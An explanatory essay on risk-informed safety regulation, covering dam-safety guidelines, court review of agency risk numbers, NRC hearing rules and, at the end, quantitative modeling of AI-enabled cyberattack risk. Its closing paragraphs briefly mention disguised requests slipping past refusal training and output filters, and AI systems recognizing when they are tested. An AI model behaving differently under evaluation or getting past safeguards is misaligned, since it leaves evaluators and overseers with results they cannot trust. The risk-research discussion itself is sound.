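Reclamation also keeps deterministic requirements. Its designers may not remove a standard feature just to save money, even if the estimated risk would stay below the guideline. They need a practical reason and formal approval to depart from the design standards.

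### A dam that meets one guideline and misses another

Suppose the dam on loose sand has two important failure modes. An earthquake would breach it almost without warning and kill 800 people. Seepage would breach it slowly enough for most people to escape, but 50 would die.

| Failure mode | Probability per year | Deaths | Annualized life loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 1 in 100,000 | 800 | 0.008 |
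| Seepage | 4 in 100,000 | 50 | 0.002 |
| Whole dam | 5 in 100,000 | 200 on average | 0.01 |

The dam's annual failure probability, 0.00005, is half the guideline of 1 in 10,000. But its annualized life loss, 0.00005 × 200 = 0.01, is ten times the guideline of 0.001. If the person most at risk has a 30 percent chance of dying when the dam fails, that person's yearly risk is 1.5 in 100,000, which also meets the Corps' individual guideline. The dam exceeds the life-loss guideline, even though each resident's risk is fairly low, because a single failure could kill so many people.

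Reclamation doesn't use an average for the whole dam because it would obscure the main problem. The average here is 200 deaths, but neither failure would kill 200 people. The separate rows show that the earthquake accounts for a fifth of the failure probability but four fifths of the expected deaths.

The team's next step depends on how confident it is. If nobody has tested the sand, the team would probably recommend drilling for samples before an expensive repair. If the samples confirm that the sand is loose, managers could hold the reservoir a few meters lower, update the evacuation plan or monitor the dam more closely until they can repair it. These interim measures don't have to bring the risk below the guideline. Reclamation considers them less urgent when a dam is unlikely to fail but failure would kill many people, because an earthquake probably won't strike in the few years before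 the repair.

If workers remove the sand, the probability of the earthquake failure might fall tenfold, to 1 in a million a year. The dam's annualized life loss would then be 0.0028, still almost three times the guideline. A filter that stops seepage from carrying soil away might cut the probability of the second failure mode to 2 in a million a year, which would bring the total to 0.0009, below the guideline. Reclamation would then consider whether other practical improvements are worth making.

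Reclamation also has to decide which dams to repair first. After deciding what work a dam needs, it gives the dam one of five priority ratings, from immediate to low. This dam would probably be rated high, the middle rating, because its risk is well above the guideline but comes mainly from a rare earthquake. A second invented dam has a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and its failure would kill 4 people. Its annualized life loss is 0.008, slightly lower than the first dam's. But if seepage is already carrying soil out of its foundation, Reclamation would probably repair the second dam first.

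### Why guidance suits an owner with a fixed budget

If the guidelines were binding limits, Reclamation would have to repair every dam that exceeded them or drain its reservoir, even if the agency had money for only a few repairs a year. Draining a reservoir takes away water, power and flood protection, and rushed construction can itself endanger a dam. Non-binding guidelines let the agency spend first where it can prevent the most harm. France and colleagues concluded that risk-informed methods had improved how Reclamation and the Corps set priorities. Their conclusion is a judgment rather than a count of lives saved, but it is plausible because the old division into safe and unsafe dams did not rank the unsafe ones for repair.

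Risk estimates also don't need to be as accurate for ranking dams, because an error that affects every dam equally doesn't change the order. But Reclamation admits that its estimates for different dams are not fully consistent, so it also considers each dam's condition.

An owner of many dams also has to consider their combined risk. If 300 dams each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year (an illustrative figure), one would fail about every 33 years on average. A guideline for a single dam does not set a tolerable failure rate for the whole group.

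A regulator that licenses private operators, by contrast, usually can't take one company's repair money and spend it on another company's worse dam, so a ranking doesn't justify leaving the first dam alone. The company may also profit from a low risk estimate, and it often produces the estimate itself. Reclamation and the Corps also have this conflict of interest, because they regulate themselves and pay for their own repairs. France and colleagues called the guidelines agency policy rather than public policy, because the agencies had set them without a public or political process.

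### FERC and other people's dams

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates nonfederal hydropower dams, including those owned by private companies. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) contain numbers much like the Corps': a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure a year, the same yearly chance of death for the person most at risk, and an annualized life loss of 0.001. FERC also rejects decisions based solely on a dam's position on a chart. According to FERC's *About Risk-Informed Decision Making (RIDM)*, these guidelines are still interim.

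The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) holds that society, not the dam's owner, determines what risk is tolerable, and that FERC acts for society. Even when a dam's risk is below the tolerable risk line, the owner still has to show that reducing it further is not reasonably practicable. FERC recommends comparing the cost of preventing one death with the value that government agencies place on preventing it, and cites a Department of Transportation figure of $9.2 million.

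Suppose a company owned the dam in the example and removing the sand cost $40 million. Over 50 years the work would prevent 0.36 deaths on average, at about $111 million per death prevented. That is 12 times the Transportation figure, before counting the flood damage avoided. An ordinary cost-benefit test might reject the repair, but FERC expects owners above the line to reduce the risk regardless of cost, except in extraordinary circumstances. Once the dam is below the line, a ratio that high would be a good argument against further work.

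One reviewer of the 2015 draft, quoted in FERC's *Comment Disposition Summary Table* (2020), worried that FERC could get "bogged down" in such ratios. The final version asks owners to document the ratio they choose and suggests they get legal advice, but it doesn't set a maximum.

An owner can normally show that a dam is safe enough by following FERC's engineering guidelines or recognized good practice. FERC will also generally accept a higher risk than those standards achieve if the owner can reliably show that the dam meets the risk guidelines. A private owner can thus use a good risk estimate to justify departing from a standard. Reclamation forbids its own designers to do this, though its ban concerns new designs and modifications, while many of the dams FERC regulates are old. The owner saves money if FERC accepts its estimate, so FERC needs people who can find the weak assumptions in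 it. France and colleagues supported FERC's move toward risk-informed regulation but said that both FERC and the private consultants that owners hire needed more staff and expertise.

FERC is stricter when a dam failure could kill 1,000 people or more but has an estimated probability below 1 in a million a year. In these cases, it expects full compliance with its essential engineering guidelines and examines how much confidence to place in the estimate.

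### Oroville

In February 2017, damage to the spillways at Oroville Dam in California forced more than 180,000 people to evacuate, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The dam itself did not breach, so the event would not count as a failure under the traditional method, and a calculation of annualized life loss would leave it out.

Reviews that looked only for breaches were bound to miss this kind of event. The Bureau of Reclamation says its teams would have excluded any scenario that ended in severe damage without a breach, even if someone had described it correctly. Reclamation also cites the January 2018 independent forensic report on Oroville, which criticized risk analysis for relying too heavily on "inherently fallible" engineering judgment. Reclamation replies that the estimates don't have to be precise to be useful. That answers the complaint about rough probabilities, but not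 the danger that a team never thinks of the scenario.

Reclamation has since started to examine "incidents", which are visible and unusual events that cause public disruption or serious economic or environmental damage but are unlikely to kill anyone directly. Analysts place them on a grid by likelihood and cost. Reclamation has no numeric guideline for them and may decide to accept some and pay for the damage if they happen. France and colleagues recommended that all three agencies also look for failure modes that don't release the reservoir.

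FERC changed its binding rules in December 2021. Hydro Leader reports that the new regulations set up two levels of safety inspection, wrote existing guidance on owners' dam safety programs into law, and updated the requirements for reporting incidents. FERC also issued draft chapters on failure modes and risk analysis for its engineering guidelines. The numeric risk guidelines stayed in the interim guidance.

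## Whether guidance numbers are predictable and can be reviewed in court

Reclamation can apply its guidelines flexibly partly because most of its decisions are about its own dams. A regulator that refuses a company a license, or grants one over the neighbors' objections, may have to defend the decision in court. How hard that is depends on the legal form of the risk number and on how the regulator's staff use it.

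### Four legal forms

Dutch planning law forbids local authorities from allowing new homes, schools or hospitals where the yearly chance of dying in an accident at a nearby hazardous site is above 1 in a million. The calculation assumes a person stays on the spot all year without shelter. Even if the site is well run, the authority can't approve the buildings. But this limit covers only the risk to an individual. For accidents that could kill many people at once, the authority must consider the risk and justify its decision, without a fixed limit.

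The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a rebuttable presumption for cancer-causing air pollutants. Since its 1989 benzene rules, it has treated a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person as the usual upper limit of acceptable risk. EPA also considers how many people are exposed and how uncertain the estimate is, so it can accept a somewhat higher risk or reject a lower one.

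*Will Risk Aversion at the NRC Avert the Energy Transition?* (Danish, Stein and Libus, 2024) traces this approach to a problem in the 1970 Clean Air Act. The Act required an "ample margin of safety", but some pollutants have no known safe level, and EPA calculated that eliminating them would close every nuclear plant, coal plant and oil refinery in the country. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told EPA to first decide what was safe without considering cost, then consider cost when deciding how much further to cut emissions. EPA applied this two-step method to benzene in 1989, and Congress later wrote it into the Act.

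The NRC's and EPA's risk numbers don't support the argument by Danish and colleagues that the NRC is far stricter than EPA. The NRC's cancer objective of 2 in a million a year comes to 1.4 in 10,000 over 70 years, slightly above EPA's benchmark. EPA also calculates the risk of getting cancer for a hypothetical person who breathes the air at a facility's fence for 70 years, while the NRC averages the risk of dying of cancer over everyone within 10 miles. The article's better evidence is a 1995 EPA analysis, which found that radiation doses from reactors were at least ten times lower than EPA would have allowed. But those doses reflect how little reactors release in normal operation, so they don't show how strict the NRC's accident objectives are.

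For airliners, the rule is qualitative and the number is in guidance. US regulations require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, but a manufacturer may propose another way of complying. Since 2024 the rule has also required that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

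The NRC's safety goals are an aim with no direct legal force.

| Legal form | Example | Number | If the estimate is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Dutch individual risk | 1 in a million a year | The authority cannot allow the homes |
| Rebuttable presumption | EPA's benzene approach | About 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | EPA needs good reasons to accept the risk |
| Figure in guidance | Airliner systems | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | The manufacturer must show compliance in another way |
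| Aim | NRC cancer objective | 2 in a million a year | The plant has not violated anything |

### When guidance becomes a rule

Guidance is generally exempt from the public comment process required for binding rules, so it is quicker to issue and easier to update. This might tempt an agency to put a number in guidance and then enforce it as if it were a rule.

In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Food and Drug Administration should have invited comments before setting an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces in corn. The agency called the number a statement of enforcement policy, but producers had to ask for an exception to exceed it, and the court found it binding in practice. The agency could still act against contaminated corn, but it would have to prove that the corn was adulterated without relying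 on the number alone.

In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the same court set aside EPA guidance on how often factories and power plants must monitor their emissions. The guidance ended with a disclaimer that it created no legal obligations, but the judges gave this little weight because EPA had led companies and state officials to believe that it would treat permits as invalid unless they followed the guidance.

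These cases give the NRC a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to keep the boundaries in Regulatory Guide 1.174 "blurry". If staff rejected every application in Region I without reading the owner's argument, an owner could claim that the guide had become a rule. The August 2026 draft guide on risk objectives for Part 53 could face the same claim if staff never accept an objective that isn't in it, though the NRC's request for comments weakens that claim. Few applicants would probably sue anyway, because they depend on the agency's cooperation for decades, so a number in guidance can bind them for a long time without a court considering it.

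The opposite mistake is to assume that guidance carries more weight in court than it does. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (Third Circuit, 1989; summarized in Environmental Law Reporter, 1989), a citizens' group complained that the NRC had licensed a Pennsylvania reactor without adequately considering design changes that could limit the harm from a severe accident. The NRC relied partly on a policy statement it had issued on such accidents. The court held that the statement lacked the force of a rule, so the agency had to support its conclusion as if the statement did not exist. It also held that a finding of adequate protection did not excuse the NRC from a separate review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.

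Issuing guidance therefore saves an agency less work than it might hope. The agency avoids the rulemaking, but it may have to justify the number again whenever someone with standing objects.

### The duty to give reasons

An agency that decides case by case has to explain its decisions. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's repeal of a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The agency had concluded that carmakers would install belts that people could easily detach. The Court accepted that this might justify no longer relying on belts, but found that the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Under *State Farm*, an agency must consider the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to its choice.

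EPA may soon face a similar challenge over a risk number. On February 24, 2026, it repealed limits it had tightened in 2024 on toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes a new argument EPA used. The Clean Air Act requires one review of the health risk that remains after regulation and another of improvements in pollution control. Earlier administrations had kept these reviews separate. EPA now holds that if the remaining cancer risk is below 1 in 1 million, cost should carry more weight in the technology review. It had estimated the highest risk from metals other than mercury at any coal plant at 0.3 in 1 million, so it would require new controls only if they were unusually cheap.

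It is reasonable to ask how much health benefit an expensive filter would bring, but EPA used the number in a review that Congress had set up separately. EPA also said there is no "particular threshold" for when a control costs too much, so only one side of the comparison has a number. Commenters pointed out that 93 percent of the industry already met the 2024 standard for particles. Hart-Curran notes that EPA never evaluated a standard between the 2012 and 2024 levels, so challengers could argue that it ignored an obvious alternative, as in *State Farm*.

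### Adequate protection in court

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) twice asked the D.C. Circuit to restrict the NRC's freedom to decide what counts as adequate protection. Both cases concerned the backfit rule for existing plants.

The NRC's 1985 backfit rule required a backfit's benefits to justify its cost. It exempted measures needed for adequate protection, but the agency told the court that it would still weigh costs if it redefined that term. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that weighing costs in this way was illegal and vacated the whole rule. It quoted with approval a statement in an earlier licensing decision that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". The NRC may not consider cost when it sets or enforces the level of adequate protection, but it may when it requires more than that level.

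The judges also suspected that the NRC had made the rule vague on purpose. They could have read it as complying with the Act, but chose not to because the agency's own explanation suggested otherwise. Judge Williams declined to join the discussion of adequate protection because the parties hadn't disputed its scope. UCS had also argued that the rule encouraged too much reliance on probabilistic risk assessment, but the court didn't address that argument.

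The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to exclude cost at both stages. UCS sued again and demanded "objective criteria" for telling which measures adequate protection required. The demand had some logic, because an agency that can consider cost only above a line, but never draws the line, can put an expensive measure on whichever side it likes. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the revised rule as written. It found that the NRC had clarified the ambiguities in the old version, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). Jamali (2015), in *Adequate protection at the DOE's nuclear facilities*, concludes from this history that regulators can decide adequate protection case by case, and that neither the courts nor the NRC considered numerical criteria practical.

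UCS could still challenge how the NRC applied the rule to a particular plant, but that case is much harder to bring because the challenger must show that the agency misjudged a technical question rather than misread a statute. According to an NRC account of a dispute over emergency plans for the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, the court declined to judge the plans by a calculated radiation dose and deferred to the agency's planning standards.

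The 1987 opinion also cited the Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The lead opinion, which four justices supported, held that "safe" did not mean free of risk and that the agency first had to find that the old limit left a significant risk. The justices didn't set a numerical threshold for significance, but they gave two examples. A 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. A reasonable person might well see a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor as significant.

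Those examples differ by a factor of a million, which leaves an agency plenty of room. The agency has nevertheless used 1 in 1,000 over a working lifetime as its benchmark. The justices offered that number as an illustration, but it has guided decades of rules, much as the NRC's 1 in 10,000 did. The decision also required the regulator to show that the risk was significant before it could tighten the limit. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the applicant has to show that its plant is safe enough to license. The agency could therefore lose in the first case, and the applicant in the second, because of the same uncertain estimate.

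### Whether a hard limit is easier to predict

The usual case for a hard limit is that everyone knows in advance what will pass. Suppose a chemical plant's benzene emissions give the nearest neighbor a lifetime cancer risk of 1.2 in 10,000, assuming 70 years of exposure (the figures are illustrative). If 1 in 10,000 were a hard limit, the plant would fail. The owner replies that the plant will run for only 40 years. Since the estimated risk is proportional to exposure, it becomes

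$$1.2 \times 10^{-4} \times \frac{40}{70} \approx 0.7 \times 10^{-4},$$

and the plant passes with room to spare. The limit hasn't changed, and neither have the emissions. The argument has moved from whether the risk is acceptable to how long a person breathes the air.

EPA settles this argument in advance by using a standard lifetime of 70 years. The Dutch go further by prescribing the calculation method and, for many sites, the software. Two consultants who study the same storage tank should then get nearly the same answer. So hard limits can be more predictable, but most of the predictability comes from fixing the calculation. NASA's contracts had a firm limit of 1 in 270, but its offices still disagreed about which debris model to use.

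When the government prescribes the model, any errors in it affect every site, and an owner with better data may have to wait for the government to update the software. Prescribing a model also works best for familiar equipment such as chlorine tanks, where an official table can list how often each part fails, but nobody could write such a table for the first reactor of a new type.

When the agency doesn't prescribe the model, a challenger who disputes its assumptions will usually lose. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court considered the NRC's assumption that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation. The Court upheld the assumption, though the agency admitted it was uncertain, and told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own area of science. A binding limit does little to protect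 neighbors if the agency can meet it by choosing an optimistic input that judges won't question.

The argument from predictability overstates how united companies are in favor of fixed numbers. Danish and colleagues complained that the NRC staff's 2023 draft of Part 53 turned nonbinding guidance into requirements, and that it told designers to keep workers' doses as low as reasonably achievable without setting a threshold that would satisfy the duty. Both complaints make sense for a company that wants to rely on a number when it meets it but still be able to dispute the number when it doesn't. EPA's presumption comes fairly close to giving companies such a number.

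A guideline gives a plant's opponent useful evidence but a weak legal claim. She can point out that the estimated risk exceeds the guideline, but the agency can answer that it considered the excess and accepted it. UCS wanted objective criteria for this reason. The agency can still respond to problems nobody foresaw, such as those with Starliner's thrusters, but it has to write out and defend its reasons each time. An agency that is losing staff may find that harder than defending one number.

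A hard limit seems worth having where the regulator can also specify how the risk is calculated and check the result. Otherwise, the limit shifts the judgment into the model, where fewer people can follow it.

### Changes since 2024

For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The UCS decisions should survive, because the D.C. Circuit found the Atomic Energy Act clear and interpreted it without deferring to the NRC.

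*Loper Bright* probably won't force the NRC to define adequate protection either. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and "adequate" is similar. Judges would then check whether the NRC had stayed within that discretion and explained its decision. They might well decide for themselves whether an agency may consider cost, but they are unlikely to decide whether a risk of 2 in a million is too high.

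Unlike *Limerick*, the Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision (2025) favored the agency on environmental review. Mondaq's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Moves Forward With NEPA Overhaul* (2025) reports that the justices gave agencies substantial deference on how far such reviews must extend, and that the NRC then told its staff to study the decision's effect on its own reviews. A group that wanted the NRC to examine more design alternatives, as in *Limerick*, would now have a harder time. *Limerick* also held that a policy statement can't substitute for reasons, and that holding did not depend on the scope of the review.

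Getting into court has also become harder. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* by six votes to three. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) explains that only someone the NRC has admitted as a party to its licensing proceeding can challenge the resulting license, and that sending comments is not enough. Some of the challengers had tried to join the proceeding, but the NRC refused them and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal.

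The NRC's rules for admitting parties therefore largely determine whose objections a judge will hear. The agency changed them in new hearing rules published on November 3, 2026, which apply to proceedings it announces on or after December 3. The National Law Review (2026) calls the new rules the biggest change to the NRC's procedures since 2004. The agency expects to finish most contested hearings in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six.

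The basic standard for admitting an objection stays the same, but a petitioner must now identify the legal requirement behind it. She could cite a hard limit directly if an applicant's estimate exceeded it, but if the estimate exceeds a guideline, she has to find a binding rule that the excess violates, such as Part 53's requirement for an acceptable risk objective, and explain the connection. The new rules make binding numbers more useful to challengers, and they come just after the NRC decided against putting such numbers in Part 53.

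Hearings used to wait until NRC staff had finished their technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, as expecting hearings to end with that review or earlier. Under a risk-informed approach, the staff decide during the review how much weight to give the applicant's risk estimate, so a challenger may have to contest the estimate before the staff have written down why they accept it. If their reasons raise a new issue after the date set for completing the hearing, the challenger must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record.

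Supporters of the change have a fair point about delay. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes the old hearings as formalistic, lengthy and costly, and often detached from any real safety issue. The NRC also dropped two of its more restrictive proposals, including one that would have made petitioners argue the merits of their objections before the agency admitted them. It maintains that applicants must meet the same safety standards as before.

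Two other changes leave less on the record. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing for certain licenses even when nobody objects. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the NRC has decided that these hearings don't require specific detailed findings, and it rescinded the rules that required environmental findings. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) mentions that the agency also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November 2026. In 1961, the Supreme Court let the government approve construction of a reactor before a final safety finding, and it counted the committee's investigation and public report among the safeguards that would follow.

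### Making discretion reviewable

A judge can check whether an agency followed its own published method and answered the main objections, though she can't easily tell whether 3 in a million is the right estimate. To check this, she needs a guideline that specifies the number, which estimate to compare with it, which hazards the estimate must cover, and what evidence would justify a departure. GAO wanted guidance like this after Davis-Besse, and the NRC refused.

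The backfit rule shows how an agency can legally require itself to explain its decisions. The 1985 version listed nine factors that the NRC had to analyze before imposing a new requirement, including the change in risk to the public, the cost, and whether added complexity might make the plant less safe. If the danger was too urgent for this analysis, the NRC could act first but had to document its reasons afterward. GAO had recommended that only a designated official be able to impose such requirements, based on a documented analysis, so that an identifiable person was accountable for each one.

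These duties mostly protect plant owners, because they apply when the NRC adds a requirement. At Davis-Besse, the agency decided not to impose one and took a year to publish its reasons. A rule requiring equally prompt reasons when staff accept a risk above a guideline, or withdraw an order they have drafted, would give people living near plants similar protection. It would take some staff time, but much less than reconstructing the decision for an inspector general.

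Recorded dissent helps a judge decide what to examine. If an engineer has written that operators would probably fail more often than the estimate assumes, the agency has to answer her objection or risk losing under *State Farm*. NASA's technical authorities have to put their views on record, but NRC staff dissents can stay unpublished, as with the 2026 inspection screening. The NRC's new hearing rules also abolish the document file that staff used to assemble for the parties, and confirm that nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications don't have to be disclosed. A challenger would probably never see an engineer's objection in the margin of a draft, so the agency would have to require staff to file dissents as separate public documents.

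## What frontier AI risk estimates can support

A guideline that a court can review also needs a risk estimate reliable enough to compare with it. Researchers have begun to estimate risks from frontier AI, mostly from people who misuse AI systems to attack computer networks. They split a harm scenario into steps, take a probability for each step from experts or test results, and combine the probabilities in a simulation. The method is modeled on PRA, but it often relies on expert opinion where reactor analysts have operating records.

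### A ransomware attack in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Most of the main contributors work at SaferAI, a research organization. For each kind of attack they multiplied four quantities:

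$$\text{Yearly damage} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attempt.

In their worked example, criminal gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers assumed that without AI there would be 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success. That comes to about $102 million in expected damage a year.

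The 6.4 percent is itself the product of the probabilities of nine uncertain steps, all of which must succeed for the attack to succeed. The gang has a 60 percent chance of getting into the network, then a 50 percent chance of running its software there, then a 70 percent chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on.

These baseline figures come from security companies, government agencies and the press, which often disagree. Recent figures for the average ransom payment range from about $550,000 to $2.73 million. The researchers checked their assumptions against a published estimate of $813 million in ransoms for 2024. Scaled up to all gangs of this type and smaller ones, the assumptions imply about $600 million a year. The total is therefore plausible, but the check can't confirm the separate inputs, because half as many attempts with twice the success rate would give the same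 total.

The researchers then asked how each quantity would change if the gangs had unrestricted use of an AI system with a given level of hacking ability. They defined each level by the hardest task the system could solve on two standard tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. Each run of the simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values.

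The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This is partly because a 60 percent chance can rise by at most two thirds, while the number of gangs has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A few very high estimates pulled the mean increase in total damage above the 75th percentile. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

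Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers used it only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, they had an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase total damage could differ more than tenfold.

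The simulated experts' answers for the ransomware scenario include the following, with the most likely value first and the 5th and 95th percentiles in parentheses:

| Quantity | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18 to 93%) | 77% (25 to 92%) |
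| Chance of running their software | 50% | 61% (10 to 92%) | 60% (23 to 90%) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% (45 to 86%) | 71% (46 to 89%) |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.84 million) | $761,000 ($381,000 to $1.53 million) |

In most rows, the most likely value rises with AI ability, but every range includes the figure without AI. In the third row, the most likely value falls slightly as the AI improves, even though the more capable system can do everything the weaker one can.

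Accounting for the AI of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the drop is a statistical artifact, because they often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. In an invented example, the baseline gives a 90 percent chance that an attack costs $1 million and a 10 percent chance that it costs $21 million, for a mean of $3 million. A new estimate of "between $1 million and $2 million" then raises the likely cost but cuts the mean in half.

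The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities. They acknowledge that they left out several factors, including any response by defenders and any safeguards on the AI system. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is meant to extend the method to biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but most of the testing so far has been on cyberattacks.

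### Bands and verbal ratings

Giving a risk estimate as a broad range may be more honest than giving a precise number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, for likelihood and another for severity. Assessors start from features of the AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backward from possible harms. They write down the evidence and assumptions for each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

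Bands avoid false precision, but combining a probability band with a cost band gives a wide range. If a harm has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion (illustrative figures), the expected loss is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. A regulator could use that range to separate large risks from trivial ones, but not to tell whether a system is just above or just below a limit.

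AI developers mostly publish safety frameworks rather than estimates of the probability of harm. After 16 of them signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies published frameworks in which certain test results trigger certain safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the thresholds are largely verbal, based on capabilities, or both. One common phrase is "meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon. Wisakanto and colleagues note that developers have started to calculate statistical uncertainty for their evaluations, but this describes the uncertainty in a test score, not the probability of harm.

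Verbal risk ratings hide disagreement. If one developer calls a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster "low" and another uses the word for 1 in 100,000, readers will think the two systems are equally safe. But a verbal rating doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

### How AI estimates differ from nuclear PRA

Reactor analysts have failure records for pumps and valves, but AI analysts lack good records even for the individual steps of an attack, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often conceal successful attacks. Murray and colleagues also concede that no objective data connect a test score to an attacker's chance of success, so experts have to guess.

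More data could narrow this gap. In some trials, novice hackers attempt a task with and without an AI system, and analysts could compare the results with the experts' estimate for the matching step. But nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack a real espionage target. Jackson and colleagues also point out that as attackers adopt AI, it becomes harder to observe what they would have achieved without it, so estimates of the baseline may get worse over time.

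A reactor also has a largely fixed design, whereas a developer can retrain an AI system and users can connect it to new tools. Analysts cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power grid. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Data about one version of an AI system may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

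PRA works best when analysts can list the ways a system fails. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts can't do this for general-purpose systems that people use in open-ended settings. Reactor analysts also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so the difference is one of degree. Some of it comes from a lack of effort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Better lists would help, but new kinds of attack would still be hard to estimate. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, an estimate that multiplies the current rate of attacks by some increase will always be zero.

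Steps in an attack may also succeed or fail together, like the pumps with a shared cause of failure. Suppose an attack has four steps and the AI gives an attacker a 50 percent chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time. Now suppose the AI is equally likely to be good at all four steps, with a 90 percent chance at each, or bad at all four, with a 10 percent chance. The average for each step is still 50 percent, but the chance of overall success is

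$$\frac{0.9^4 + 0.1^4}{2} \approx 0.33,$$

or five times higher. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues capture part of this by tying the estimates for each step to the AI's test scores.

Safeguards raise the same issue, because a disguised request might get past both an AI system's training to refuse and a separate filter on its answers. More data would help a lot here, because developers can test both safeguards on the same requests and count how often both fail.

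Estimating AI misuse poses the kind of problem that reactor analysts avoid when they leave sabotage out of PRA. Unlike pumps, attackers look for weaknesses and change tactics when defenders fix something. Collecting more records of past attacks won't solve this, since the records describe tactics that attackers may have dropped. Experts at the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues also worried that some AI systems can recognize when they are being tested, which makes the test results harder to trust.

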